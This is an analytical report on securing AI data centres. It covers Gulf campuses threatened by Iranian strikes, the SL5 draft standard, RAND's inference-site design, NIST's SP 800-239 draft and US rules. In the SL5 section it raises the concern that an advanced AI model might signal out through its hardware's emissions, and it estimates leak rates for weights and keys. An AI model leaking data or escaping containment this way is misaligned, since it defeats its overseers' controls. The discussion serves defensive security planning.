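The largest AI project in the region is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of the site. The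 site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

The UAE has been revising the plan, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed sources. The original design put everything on 26 square kilometres. Officials now expect to build the first phase there, with some extra protection, and spread the rest across the country. They are considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. The designs include interceptors for drones and missiles and equipment to jam their signals. Blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling are also likely.

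Reuters could not find out how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect costs and deadlines. G42 said that work was going ahead as planned and that it kept the project's details under review. In December G42's data centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of computing capacity, and was moving on to commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. That was nine months after the first strikes, which is little time to redesign buildings already under construction. The enemy has published the site's location, so the site will fail the timing test if the interceptors or spare cooling arrive after the accelerators.

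OpenAI's commitment to the campus is uncertain. It was supposed to take one gigawatt, a fifth of the campus, but had not signed a lease by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. That month, OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE. In November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and the use of AI in public services. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) adds that funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI clearly still wants Abu Dhabi as a partner, but these agreements do not oblige it to put its machines there.

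### Location and fortification

Ordinary data centre security, such as fences and badge readers, does not protect against drone strikes. AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf states, notes that AWS designs its physical protection mainly to keep out intruders.

Fortification works best for equipment that can be kept entirely underground, such as backup drives in a mountain vault. A training cluster is less suited to this because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. An underground 100-megawatt hall still has to get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat, usually through equipment on the surface, and its power lines and optical fibres have to come in from outside. An attacker who cannot reach the accelerators can target the cooling equipment, power lines or fibres instead. Duplicate chillers and several well-separated power connections may therefore be more useful than a thicker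 roof.

Splitting a five-gigawatt campus into five equal sites would limit the damage from one successful strike to a fifth of the capacity. But each site would need its own guarded perimeter and air defences, and perhaps its own copy of the weights. The UAE's plan to disperse its campus makes sense as a defence against missiles, but it makes protecting against spies and disloyal staff more expensive.

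Distance from a likely war protects a data centre more than any of these measures. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, argues that large countries such as the US and China gain some protection by building at home, since only the most aggressive attacks would reach those sites. Iran could hit an American company in the Gulf with much less risk of escalation than if it had attacked American soil. A foreign site also depends on the host country's air defences, its relations with its neighbours and its willingness to protect a foreign company's property during a war.

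There are still reasons to build in the Gulf. The region offers energy and capital while grid connections are delaying projects in the US. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing, according to the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington. The institute thinks Iran designed its attacks to make investors nervous about such projects. Local customers also benefit from having machines nearby. A sensible compromise would be for a company to serve them from the Gulf with models it can also run elsewhere, and to keep its largest training runs and anything it cannot replace out of range of attack. Some sites in the Gulf would still be at risk, but losing one would disrupt local service rather than the development of the company's next model.

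Distance from the fighting does not guarantee safety either. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on lorries and used them to damage bombers at bases thousands of kilometres from the front. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports experts' concerns that sites in the US could also be vulnerable to physical strikes, and that the Pentagon has little spare computing capacity to replace what it might lose in a war.

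### Who should pay

Data centre owners can reasonably pay for remote backups, stronger walls and duplicate cooling, because they choose the site and profit from it. It is harder to make them responsible for air defence, because US law generally forbids private companies to jam or shoot down drones, and few people would want Amazon to decide when to fire a missile over a city. A radar and interceptor system also protects neighbours who have not paid for it. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so an owner cannot easily pass the risk to an insurer.

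If the state protected data centres for free, a company could keep the profits from a cheap site near an enemy while taxpayers bought the interceptors, and it would have too little reason to build somewhere safer. The fairest arrangement is probably for the government to operate the defences and charge the owner for at least part of the extra cost. Who pays matters less in Abu Dhabi, because the state is so closely involved in the project that it will bear much of the cost anyway.

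Air defence is affordable for a very large site. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs roughly $1 billion, or about 3 per cent of the price of Stargate UAE, and cheaper guns and interceptors are better suited to drones. For a $1 billion data centre, however, the same battery would roughly double the cost. Axios counted nearly 3,000 new data centres planned or under construction in the US in late 2025, and no government could defend all of them this way. It would have to choose the few whose loss would most harm the country. The Modern War Institute considers this a task for defence planners if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen huge campuses.

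### Threats inside the United States

Lone attackers and small groups are a more likely danger in the US than foreign missiles. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia and hoped to disable much of the internet. He tried to buy explosives from an undercover agent and was sentenced to ten years in prison. Distance from the road, vehicle barriers and police work all help against an attacker like this, and spare zones would limit the effect of a successful bombing.

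Local anger about data centres has also put people at risk. In 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis official during a dispute over data centres. Stronger perimeters will not protect the people who approve, build and run these sites when they are at home. Companies can help by funding protection for threatened staff and by dealing openly with complaints about power, water and noise before they start building. Most opponents use hearings, lawsuits and votes, so treating them all as security threats would be unfair and would probably make the anger worse.

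## Designing a data centre to resist a state: the SL5 draft standard and RAND's design

The UAE began revising its Abu Dhabi campus after construction had started. Two groups have tried to work out what a data centre needs from the start to keep out the most capable states. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published its draft standard for companies that train leading models and use them for research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, proposes a design for sites that only run finished models.

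### The attacker and the deadline

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft after nine months of workshops. About 100 people gave technical advice, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and colocation providers. The acknowledgements list senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, with the caveat that they do not necessarily endorse the contents. The draft is good evidence of what experts think a site would need, but no company has promised to follow it.

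The SL5 draft standard assumes an attacker with the resources of a state operation: 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, and skills years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can also use the state's infrastructure and footholds the state has spent decades acquiring. For comparison, the four largest builders together plan to spend $1 billion about every 12 hours in 2026.

Thiergart and colleagues expect a company to need this protection when its models come close to doing AI research by themselves. They argue that a model is then worth more to its owner as a researcher than as a product, and that rival states have strong reasons to steal or sabotage it. The draft therefore covers the company's research code and the models' inputs and outputs as well as the weights.

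The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to reach it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare. A company would need many others, most of which are already in US government standards for secret systems.

### From a researcher's screen to the weights

Under the draft, a researcher developing a faster way to train a model works in a protected room, on a computer connected to the company's SL5 network. This network has no link to the internet or any other outside network, but it can include several offices and data centres. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

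A public dataset that the researcher wants to use first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal network. Automated tools check it for material designed to corrupt or manipulate an AI model, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available tools cannot reliably stop a sophisticated attacker, so this barrier depends on research that may not succeed.

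Researchers run early trials outside the enclave that holds the most important weights. Outside it, they can change code quickly and test it on less important models. AI models that write and run their own experiments also do so outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges.

If the idea works, the researcher will want to try it on the company's best model, inside the enclave, where nobody may write code interactively. The new code must first pass tests designed with a state attacker in mind, and then the company signs it digitally. The enclave runs only software the company has approved, and its accelerators check the signature again before executing anything.

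Code with a valid signature can still be used to do harm. An intruder might run several approved operations in an unintended order and leak data that none of them would leak alone. The draft suggests that the accelerator's firmware could enforce an approved sequence, or that programmers could merge many small operations into one larger program and check it as a whole. It is unclear whether either remedy is practical for everyday training.

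The results come back through the capped connection, preferably as a short summary. If the run crashes, the researcher has to correct the code outside the enclave and have it tested and signed again, because they cannot log in to debug it there. If each round took a day and the code needed five attempts, a job that now takes an afternoon would take a working week.

### Rooms built for secrets

All the equipment on the SL5 network, including the researcher's computer, must be in rooms built to part of ICD 705, the US standard for places where officials handle sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier that blocks sound. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and builders must seal the openings for pipes, ducts and cables. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following a colleague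 in. Phones, other wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

Sensors must cover the entrances and the space inside. ICD 705 allows guards five minutes to respond to an alarm where secret material is stored in the open, and 15 minutes where it is locked away. A running server hall presumably counts as open storage, so a remote site would need its own guards around the clock.

Government officials accredit the intelligence agencies' rooms, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site manager does so. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives real assurance. There is good reason to doubt it, because the person who certifies the room works for the company that wants to open it on time. The same pressure leads ordinary sites to open before their perimeter systems work.

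### Signals that escape from the equipment

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves, and its power use rises and falls with the work it is doing. Someone who measures these effects can sometimes infer the data inside, a kind of leak called a side channel. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that inexpensive equipment outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen inside it. The US government's protections against such leaks are called TEMPEST.

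The draft requires metal shielding around the rooms. It also requires equipment that smooths the power supply, so that nobody can work out what the computers are doing from the power lines. The racks in the enclave need their own shielding, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. This is hard to achieve around a rack that draws more than 100 kilowatts, because the coolant pipes and power cables have to pass through the shield, and a small unfiltered gap can let high-frequency signals out.

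An attacker could also create signals on purpose. In 2018 researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed that malicious software could send data along a building's power lines at up to 1,000 bits a second by varying the load on a processor. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced AI model might use its hardware's emissions to communicate in a similar way.

At 1,000 bits a second, a 2 TB model would take about 500 years to leak, or 32 years with 16-fold compression. A 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. A thief with the key could read any encrypted copy of the weights they obtained, such as one on a drive in transit. On the published evidence, shielding matters much more for keys and other small secrets than for the weights themselves. A state may have faster secret methods, but they would need to be thousands of times faster to threaten the weights directly.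 The draft leaves open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

Some of this protection may also be possible to add after a data centre is built. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, deals with an existing site whose operator may be cheating on an international agreement. Inspectors would intercept the traffic to and from the accelerators, and would have to block side channels that bypass their equipment. These defences have a different purpose, but similar ones could help a company that has already built its data halls.

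### Accelerators that do not trust their host

In a server, an ordinary processor called the host loads programs and data onto the accelerator. An intruder who controls the host can usually read the accelerator's memory too. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to prevent this. Nvidia says encrypted memory keeps the host from reading the weights while a model runs. The hardware also produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, and the weights' owner can check this record before releasing the decryption key.

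The draft requires the accelerator to control this protection itself. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host's access to its memory before decrypting them. It encrypts any data that has to leave before restoring the host's access. It also encrypts data sent to other accelerators, accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and detects physical tampering, to which it may respond by erasing its secrets.

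Current chips do not do all of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected area in the host's processor, and manufacturers do not promise to stop physical attacks. In October 2025 university researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they connected equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. They could then undermine Nvidia's protection too. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a repair technician has, so until chips improve, their security depends on guards, escorts and locked racks.

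The chips are improving. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell, extends encryption across a whole rack. This should protect the links between accelerators, but it does not by itself make an accelerator independent of its host or resistant to tampering. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the need to trust the host. It was made for Huawei's Ascend chips, so American companies cannot simply buy it, but it shows that removing this need is technically feasible.

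### What companies have to decide years ahead

Some of these measures can wait, while others depend on decisions that companies are making now.

| Measure | When the company has to decide | Why it is hard to add later |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in accelerators | Before the manufacturer completes the chip's design | Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip |
| Sealed, shielded rooms | Before building the hall | Workers would have to refit every pipe, duct and cable opening in a working hall |
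| An enclave large enough for training | Before choosing the site and its power supply | Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network may join two |
| Shielded racks | Before designing the cooling | The pipes and cables have to fit the shielding |
| Code signing and narrow permissions | Can come later | Mostly software and working habits, though staff need practice |

These deadlines are the best argument that how data centres are built now will determine how secure they are later. A company that discovers in 2028 that a state is trying to steal its model can change its passwords in a day, but it cannot redesign its chips or merge two linked campuses. Its existing building may have decades of use left.

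The argument is weaker if the company needs only one secure site. Most of its data centres could stay as they are while it builds a new one for its most important models. xAI got its first cluster running in less than eight months, and even a much slower project could finish by 2029. The company would still need a site with enough power, and reserving one now is easier than finding one in a hurry.

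It cannot speed up the chips in the same way. Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers have to ask for them while the chip is still being designed. If a feature takes three years to deliver, one requested when the draft appeared would arrive in March 2029. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's own project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, predicts that on the current path SL5 will probably come after automated AI research. The first models that need this protection will therefore probably lack part of it, even if builders start preparing now.

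### RAND's smaller problem

RAND's design avoids much of this delay by leaving out training and research. A site that only runs finished models (inference) does not need to accept new code every day or connect researchers to the machines. RAND says such a site could reach SL5 and that companies or governments can build it today with proven technologies.

The design divides the site into strictly separate parts, so that an intruder in one cannot move freely into the next. Data passes between them through one-way links called data diodes. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so no software fault can make data flow backwards. Answers still have to leave the site, and somebody could hide stolen data in them. But intruders normally send a command, see the result and adjust, which is much harder when every message must follow a fixed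 route through narrow checkpoints.

RAND relies on formal methods for the most critical components, including the rules for passing data between parts of the system. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input, whereas testing checks only some inputs. The proof does not help if the specification is wrong or if an attacker exploits a physical effect that the specification leaves out.

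Formal verification works best on small programs. The best-known example, an operating-system core called seL4, had about 8,700 lines of code when its developers completed the proof in 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work. AI models can now do much of that labour, but somebody still has to specify correctly what the program should do. This is one reason RAND wants purpose-built equipment with as few features as possible.

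*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) looks like an earlier stage of the same work. Comer, a RAND researcher, and Young listed the steps involved in running a data centre, removed every step and feature they could do without, and then set rules for the rest. The resulting site tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software, has no ordinary networking, restricts what people can bring in and keeps very few staff on the premises. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

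| | SL5 draft | RAND's design |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
| New software | Allowed after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Data leaving | Capped by hardware | One-way links and verified rules |
| Readiness | 2028 or 2029, if suitable chips exist | Possible now, according to RAND |

The restrictions rule out much of what customers pay for. A model in such a site could not freely browse the web or use outside software, and replacing it with a newer one would be slow. Because the software is kept unchanged, known flaws may also remain for a long time. This would be reckless at a neocloud, where attackers can reach the machines over the internet, but it is more reasonable here because an attacker has few ways to reach the flaws. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that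 it does not suit most other uses.

RAND's claim that the site can be built today is compatible with its 2024 judgement that SL5 was impossible with existing products, because RAND has made the problem smaller and now proposes custom equipment. But it recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so "can be built" means only that the necessary technology exists. Nobody has yet shown that a complete site would keep out a leading state.

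The site also cannot protect a model from theft before it arrives. If a company trains a model in an SL3 data centre and then moves it to an SL5 inference site, a spy will try to steal it from the training site. The design is still useful to a military user, because it makes the model harder to tamper with or disable once it is in use.

### The nearest thing to a real site

No company appears to have said publicly that it is building a data centre to either design. A government could be building one in secret, and a company might not want to disclose one.

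Anthropic's trial environments are the closest public attempt by an AI company at such a design. Anthropic originally aimed to simulate, at very small scale, isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. It moved the deadline for an initial analysis from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to prioritise more ordinary security improvements. By October it had also listed the controls it would need and started introducing some of them into its working systems. It has not published how much the isolation slowed its staff.

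Governments have gone further with isolation. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet for US intelligence agencies. The work took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. The model could read files but did not learn from them, much like the fixed systems that RAND proposes. This shows that a company can isolate inference in an existing facility, given time, but the result may not meet SL5 because isolation is only one of the barriers.

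### How far companies have got

No public audit has rated a leading AI company on RAND's scale. Available estimates come from people who know the field but either have seen little direct evidence or do not say what they have seen.

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated from her dealings with companies that most were between SL2 and SL3. She added that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post published later that year on the blog AI Lab Watch, put OpenAI slightly above SL2. The author called this a guess because OpenAI had said almost nothing specific about its security. Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2, which the author found entirely credible, although the company had not explained the claim.

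The 2026 article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. They may have improved since 2025, or a different author may just have judged them more generously. In a study of how to protect algorithms, RAND thought that most leading developers might already follow the measures for its lower levels, because these resemble ordinary good practice. But following the measures for a level is weaker evidence that a company has reached it than stopping the attackers who define that level.

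None of the estimates puts any company near SL5. They differ by about one level, so it is unclear whether these companies could stop a criminal syndicate. Only trial attacks by skilled outsiders, with published results, would show which estimate is right.

### Cost, speed and who needs SL5

There appears to be no public estimate of the cost of an SL5 site. Shielded halls and racks would add to construction costs, but lost computing time could cost more. Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $8.5 billion a year, so each 1 per cent of performance lost to encryption or checking would waste about $85 million annually.

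Governments may have to pay for some of this security. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Partnerships between governments and companies, intended partly to fund protection that no single company could justify commercially, came sixth. Several of the authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from some of the recommendations. The firm has less obvious reason to favour new hardware.

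Slower research is a more serious objection. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals and SL5 slows its research by a quarter. After a year it has done nine months' work and lost its lead. But the company may lose its lead in a day if a rival steals its best model. The slowdown is therefore worth accepting if theft is likely enough, or if rivals have to accept it too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now makes a similar argument about its own safety policy, that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

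The draft partly addresses this objection by letting a company build the rooms and order the chips now, then work normally until the danger justifies the strictest rules, which slow research. Protected offices in cities also help with Thiergart's worry that top engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. She also warned that the strict separation of information usual in government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The draft's freer outer network should help, but nobody has published a test of how much.

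People also disagree about whether even the most advanced companies need SL5. In its safety policy, Anthropic recommends protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry, even for models that can automate AI research. It said in February 2026 that a company might be unable to meet SL5 on its own. A target that companies can reach may improve security more than one they ignore. But if a model could do the work of a leading research team, a rival state would surely make stealing it one of its few top priorities, and SL4 is not meant to stop such an attempt.

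Most commercial data centres do not need SL5. A site that runs small or openly available models has no secret weights to protect, although it must still guard against sabotage and outages. Problems arise when a company sells access to a model whose weights need the strictest protection, as may be the case with Anthropic's Fable 5. If the company trained such a model in an SL5 enclave but served it from 20 ordinary sites, a spy could try to steal the weights from the least secure of those sites.

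## Government standards: the NIST draft on AI data centres

The SL5 draft and RAND's design are voluntary. A government standard could have more force, and the first US step towards one for AI data centres is SP 800-239, a July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson. It divides a site's computers into computing, storage, access and management zones, analyses threats, and offers some general advice. NIST plans to build detailed guidelines on it later, but private companies won't have to follow those either unless a law or contract requires it.

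### The comparison with supercomputers

NIST started from scientific supercomputers because it had already studied them. After a 2024 analysis of their security, it wrote an overlay, a document that adapts a catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. The catalogue was SP 800-53, which federal agencies have to use. Like supercomputers, AI data centres link thousands of processors through fast networks, so Guo and Tomlinson looked for differences between the two.

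| Zone | Scientific supercomputer | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Simulations that use 32- or 64-bit numbers | Densely packed accelerators of many designs, increasingly using 16- or 8-bit numbers |
| Storage | Fast file systems for very large datasets | Mainly object storage, which holds raw files cheaply, with links to databases and outside sources |
| Access | Logins and data transfers for authorised users | The same, plus a gateway for requests to AI models |
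| Management | Configuration, job scheduling and monitoring | The same, with much more logging and more compliance checks |

Shorter numbers make training faster and save power, but they also make the weights easier to steal, because going from 16 bits to 8 halves the weights' size.

The access zone changes the most. Operators of a supercomputer centre usually know who its users are, while an AI site may receive text from millions of strangers, some of whom try to make the model misbehave. The storage zone is also more exposed, because models increasingly fetch outside documents while answering.

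The comparison is less helpful for judging who will attack. In May 2020 intruders used stolen logins to get into several European supercomputers, apparently to mine cryptocurrency. A site that holds a leading model's weights also attracts foreign intelligence services. Guo and Tomlinson mention state-sponsored attackers, but they don't set security levels like RAND's or specify which attackers a site should be able to stop.

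### The threats

The draft describes 14 kinds of threat or difficulty, and ranks attacks on firmware among the most significant. Many of the others come from customers sharing hardware. If a provider does not clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. One customer might also corrupt another's model using Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. In 2025 University of Toronto researchers flipped bits this way on an Nvidia workstation card, and a single flipped bit cut an image model's accuracy from about 80 per cent to below 1 per cent. The attack did not work on the data centre accelerator they tested, which has a different kind of memory, so the danger to large AI sites is still uncertain.

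Sharing also creates what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator needs to know that nobody is running harmful code. The operator cannot check everything without seeing some of what the other two want to hide.

Attackers who have not broken in can still cause an outage by sending requests that need unusually heavy computation. If each of these requests takes 100 times as much work as a normal one, an attacker who sends 1 per cent of all requests roughly doubles the load.

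Engineers can also unknowingly install malicious software themselves. In December 2022, somebody published a malicious package with the same name as a component used by PyTorch, a popular AI framework. Some test versions of PyTorch then downloaded the malicious package automatically.

Guo and Tomlinson write that AI companies often adopt hardware and software faster than anyone can develop security protocols for them, and that intense demand has helped to create a "poorly secured supply chain". They offer no measurements, so this is expert opinion, but it is notable because it appears in a US government document while the government is trying to speed up construction.

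### The recommendations

Most of the draft's six recommendations are familiar good practice:

- Protect the gateway, and record requests and answers so that staff can spot suspicious patterns.
- Monitor who uses the data and models.
- Trust no user or machine by default, and use hardware that can verify its own software and protect data in use.
- Require a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.
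- Make training able to continue when equipment fails.
- Include security and ways of checking it in the design from the start.

The advice on equipment failure may have a security benefit that the draft does not mention. When a machine fails partway through a training step, the others can redo the lost part instead of returning to a checkpoint. An operator that relied on this might save checkpoints less often and so have fewer copies of the weights to guard.

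Some of the advice is too optimistic. Guo and Tomlinson write that a zero-trust approach, which trusts nothing by default, prevents an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing a model. That depends on the component, since a compromised management controller may give the attacker control of a server that holds the model's weights. They also expect confidential computing to keep data from the operator, but the TEE.fail researchers got around it with cheap equipment and physical access to a server.

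The recommendations contain no figures or tests that an operator could pass or fail. For example, the draft notes that high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through their gateways, but does not explain how to choose the limit. This is reasonable for a preliminary analysis, but it means that an auditor could not use the draft to compare two sites.

### What NIST left for later

The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff to a separate initiative. They do discuss tampered parts and disloyal insiders as threats, but give little specific advice about either.

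NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, which announced a workshop held on 22 and 23 July, lists operational technology, construction, and physical and personnel security among the topics. No draft from the separate initiative appears to be public yet. In September, however, NIST issued a draft revision of SP 800-82, its general guide to operational technology, which also covers factories and power stations.

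NIST has unfortunately begun with the computers, which are much easier to change later than the building. Guidance on where to put the fence, checkpoints and chillers is most useful before construction, and companies are building now without it.

### A year of drafting and a year of building

The work began with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. According to *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary from the US standards institute ANSI, the plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. It gave the lead to the defence department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST. The law firm Akin Gump reported in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* that officials expected to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months. NIST published its preliminary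 analysis four days after the twelve months ended.

On the same day as the plan, the president signed an order to speed up construction. It streamlined federal permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The order also revoked one signed by President Biden in January 2025, which would have required companies building AI data centres on federal land to follow standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including the protection of model weights.

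| Date | Standards | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | The Action Plan calls for standards | xAI is five months into work on Colossus 2 |
| 19 October 2025 | No draft | The first cluster at Colossus 2 is running |
| 15 June 2026 | No draft | Colossus 2 can power about 946 megawatts of computing equipment |
| 27 July 2026 | NIST publishes SP 800-239 as a draft | The four largest spenders are on course to invest at least $720 billion this year |
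| 25 September 2026 | Comments close | Work continues on the first buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus |
| Late November 2026 | NIST's publications list shows no later version up to 19 November | Epoch AI is tracking 99 large sites with 20.4 gigawatts |

If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spread their investment evenly over each year, they spent about $600 billion between the plan and the draft, and another $120 billion during the 60-day comment period. Some of that money went to things other than AI data centres.

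For supercomputers, NIST published the first draft of its analysis in February 2023 and the first draft of the overlay in January 2025, 23 months later. At the same pace, a draft overlay for AI data centres would appear in June 2028. A company that started building a site like Stargate Abilene when SP 800-239 came out would have nearly finished it by then. NIST may move faster this time because it can reuse the earlier work, but it has not announced a date.

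### Where general standards fail

Until then, operators have to rely on standards for ordinary computer systems. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a study by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared the most widely used of these with the needs of a data centre that a single company owns and uses to train leading models. The standards it covered included the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, SP 800-53, and SOC 2, an audit scheme that many cloud customers ask for.

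**Traffic inside the cluster.** A training cluster moves far too much data to send it all through devices that inspect it for attacks, as an office network can. If each of the 110,000 accelerators in Colossus 2's first cluster had a connection of 400 gigabits a second, together they could send 44 million gigabits a second. Inspecting all of that would take 44,000 devices that each handled 1,000 gigabits a second, which is about the limit of the largest firewalls. The devices would also slow down the network, which the chips use constantly to exchange data. Many clusters let one machine read and write another's memory directly, which bypasses the operating system and the security software that runs on it.

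General standards do not define checkpoints, weights or training runs as critical assets. An operator can therefore pass an audit while treating a checkpoint as an ordinary backup, even though it is a portable copy of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends strictly controlling access to checkpoints wherever they are stored and checking that nobody has altered them.

**Emissions.** Standards rarely call for enough protection against signals that leak from equipment, except at sites that handle government secrets. SP 800-53 has a control for this, but NIST left it out of all three of the catalogue's baselines, its standard selections of controls. An agency could therefore adopt the strictest baseline, with about 370 controls, without considering the problem.

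The study also found weaknesses in guidance on management networks, where one intrusion can spread across a cluster. It found no common vocabulary for events such as stolen weights or a poisoned training run, so two companies may record the same kind of attack differently, and nobody can count how often it happens. NIST has started on this problem with a workshop in May, where more than 400 people discussed how to handle such incidents, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence". The agency now plans to update its general guide to incident response.

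Despite these gaps, the Foundation for American Innovation found that many of the existing catalogue's controls still apply directly, and regards them as a basis for any new guidance. For example, SP 800-53 already has a control for protecting the confidentiality and integrity of backups, so an overlay mainly needs to state that checkpoints count as backups and should get the strongest version of that protection. Traffic inside the cluster is harder for an overlay to address, because no equipment exists that can inspect it at full speed.

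The study recommends an overlay that starts from the strictest baseline. NIST's supercomputer overlay starts from the middle one, which has about 80 fewer controls, so copying it for AI data centres would fall short of that recommendation. NIST is already writing overlays for AI systems, but they concern the software an organisation runs rather than the data centre that houses it. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes them as covering uses such as generative AI and agents.

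The study compared documents and did not inspect any sites. A good operator may have filled these gaps with its own rules, as Anthropic did with its limits on outbound data. But when each company invents its own controls, customers have no common way to judge them.

### What binds American operators

No US law sets a general security standard for private AI data centres. Federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, and so must cloud companies that sell to them through FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. This requirement applies to many of the largest providers, but only for the systems they offer to the government, so it may not apply to a site where a company trains its own model.

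SP 800-239 could become binding in the same way. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that earlier NIST publications have ended up in federal contracts and regulators' expectations. It advises companies to ask NIST for flexibility while the text is a draft. Its prediction is plausible given the history of SP 800-53, though the firm has clients who would benefit from lighter requirements.

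The defence act for 2026 takes a similar approach, directing the Pentagon to write a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, covering model weights as well as software, and to apply it to contractors. No framework appears to have been published yet, and a company with no defence contracts would not have to follow it.

The US government has abandoned two broader measures. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It never issued a final rule, and President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025. That same month, the Biden administration had issued the second measure, the AI diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained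 with more than 10^26 calculations, and set security conditions for storing such weights abroad. Commerce announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. Both measures were mainly about foreign customers and foreign sites, so neither would have protected a model stored in Texas from a disloyal employee. The Commerce rule on Chinese equipment, which would have addressed a different risk, has been shelved.

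Data centres are also not on the US government's list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, although some operators belong to the information technology or communications sectors. Adding data centres to the list would give them a lead agency for advice and warnings about threats, but Congress or a regulator would still have to act to require security measures such as fences.

One law, the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act, did set minimum requirements, including physical security, for data centres that US federal agencies use, but it expired at the end of September 2026 without a replacement. In August, TechRadar warned that this would remove a standard against which private operators quietly measure themselves. Its article mentions Britain only as a country that has classed data centres as critical.

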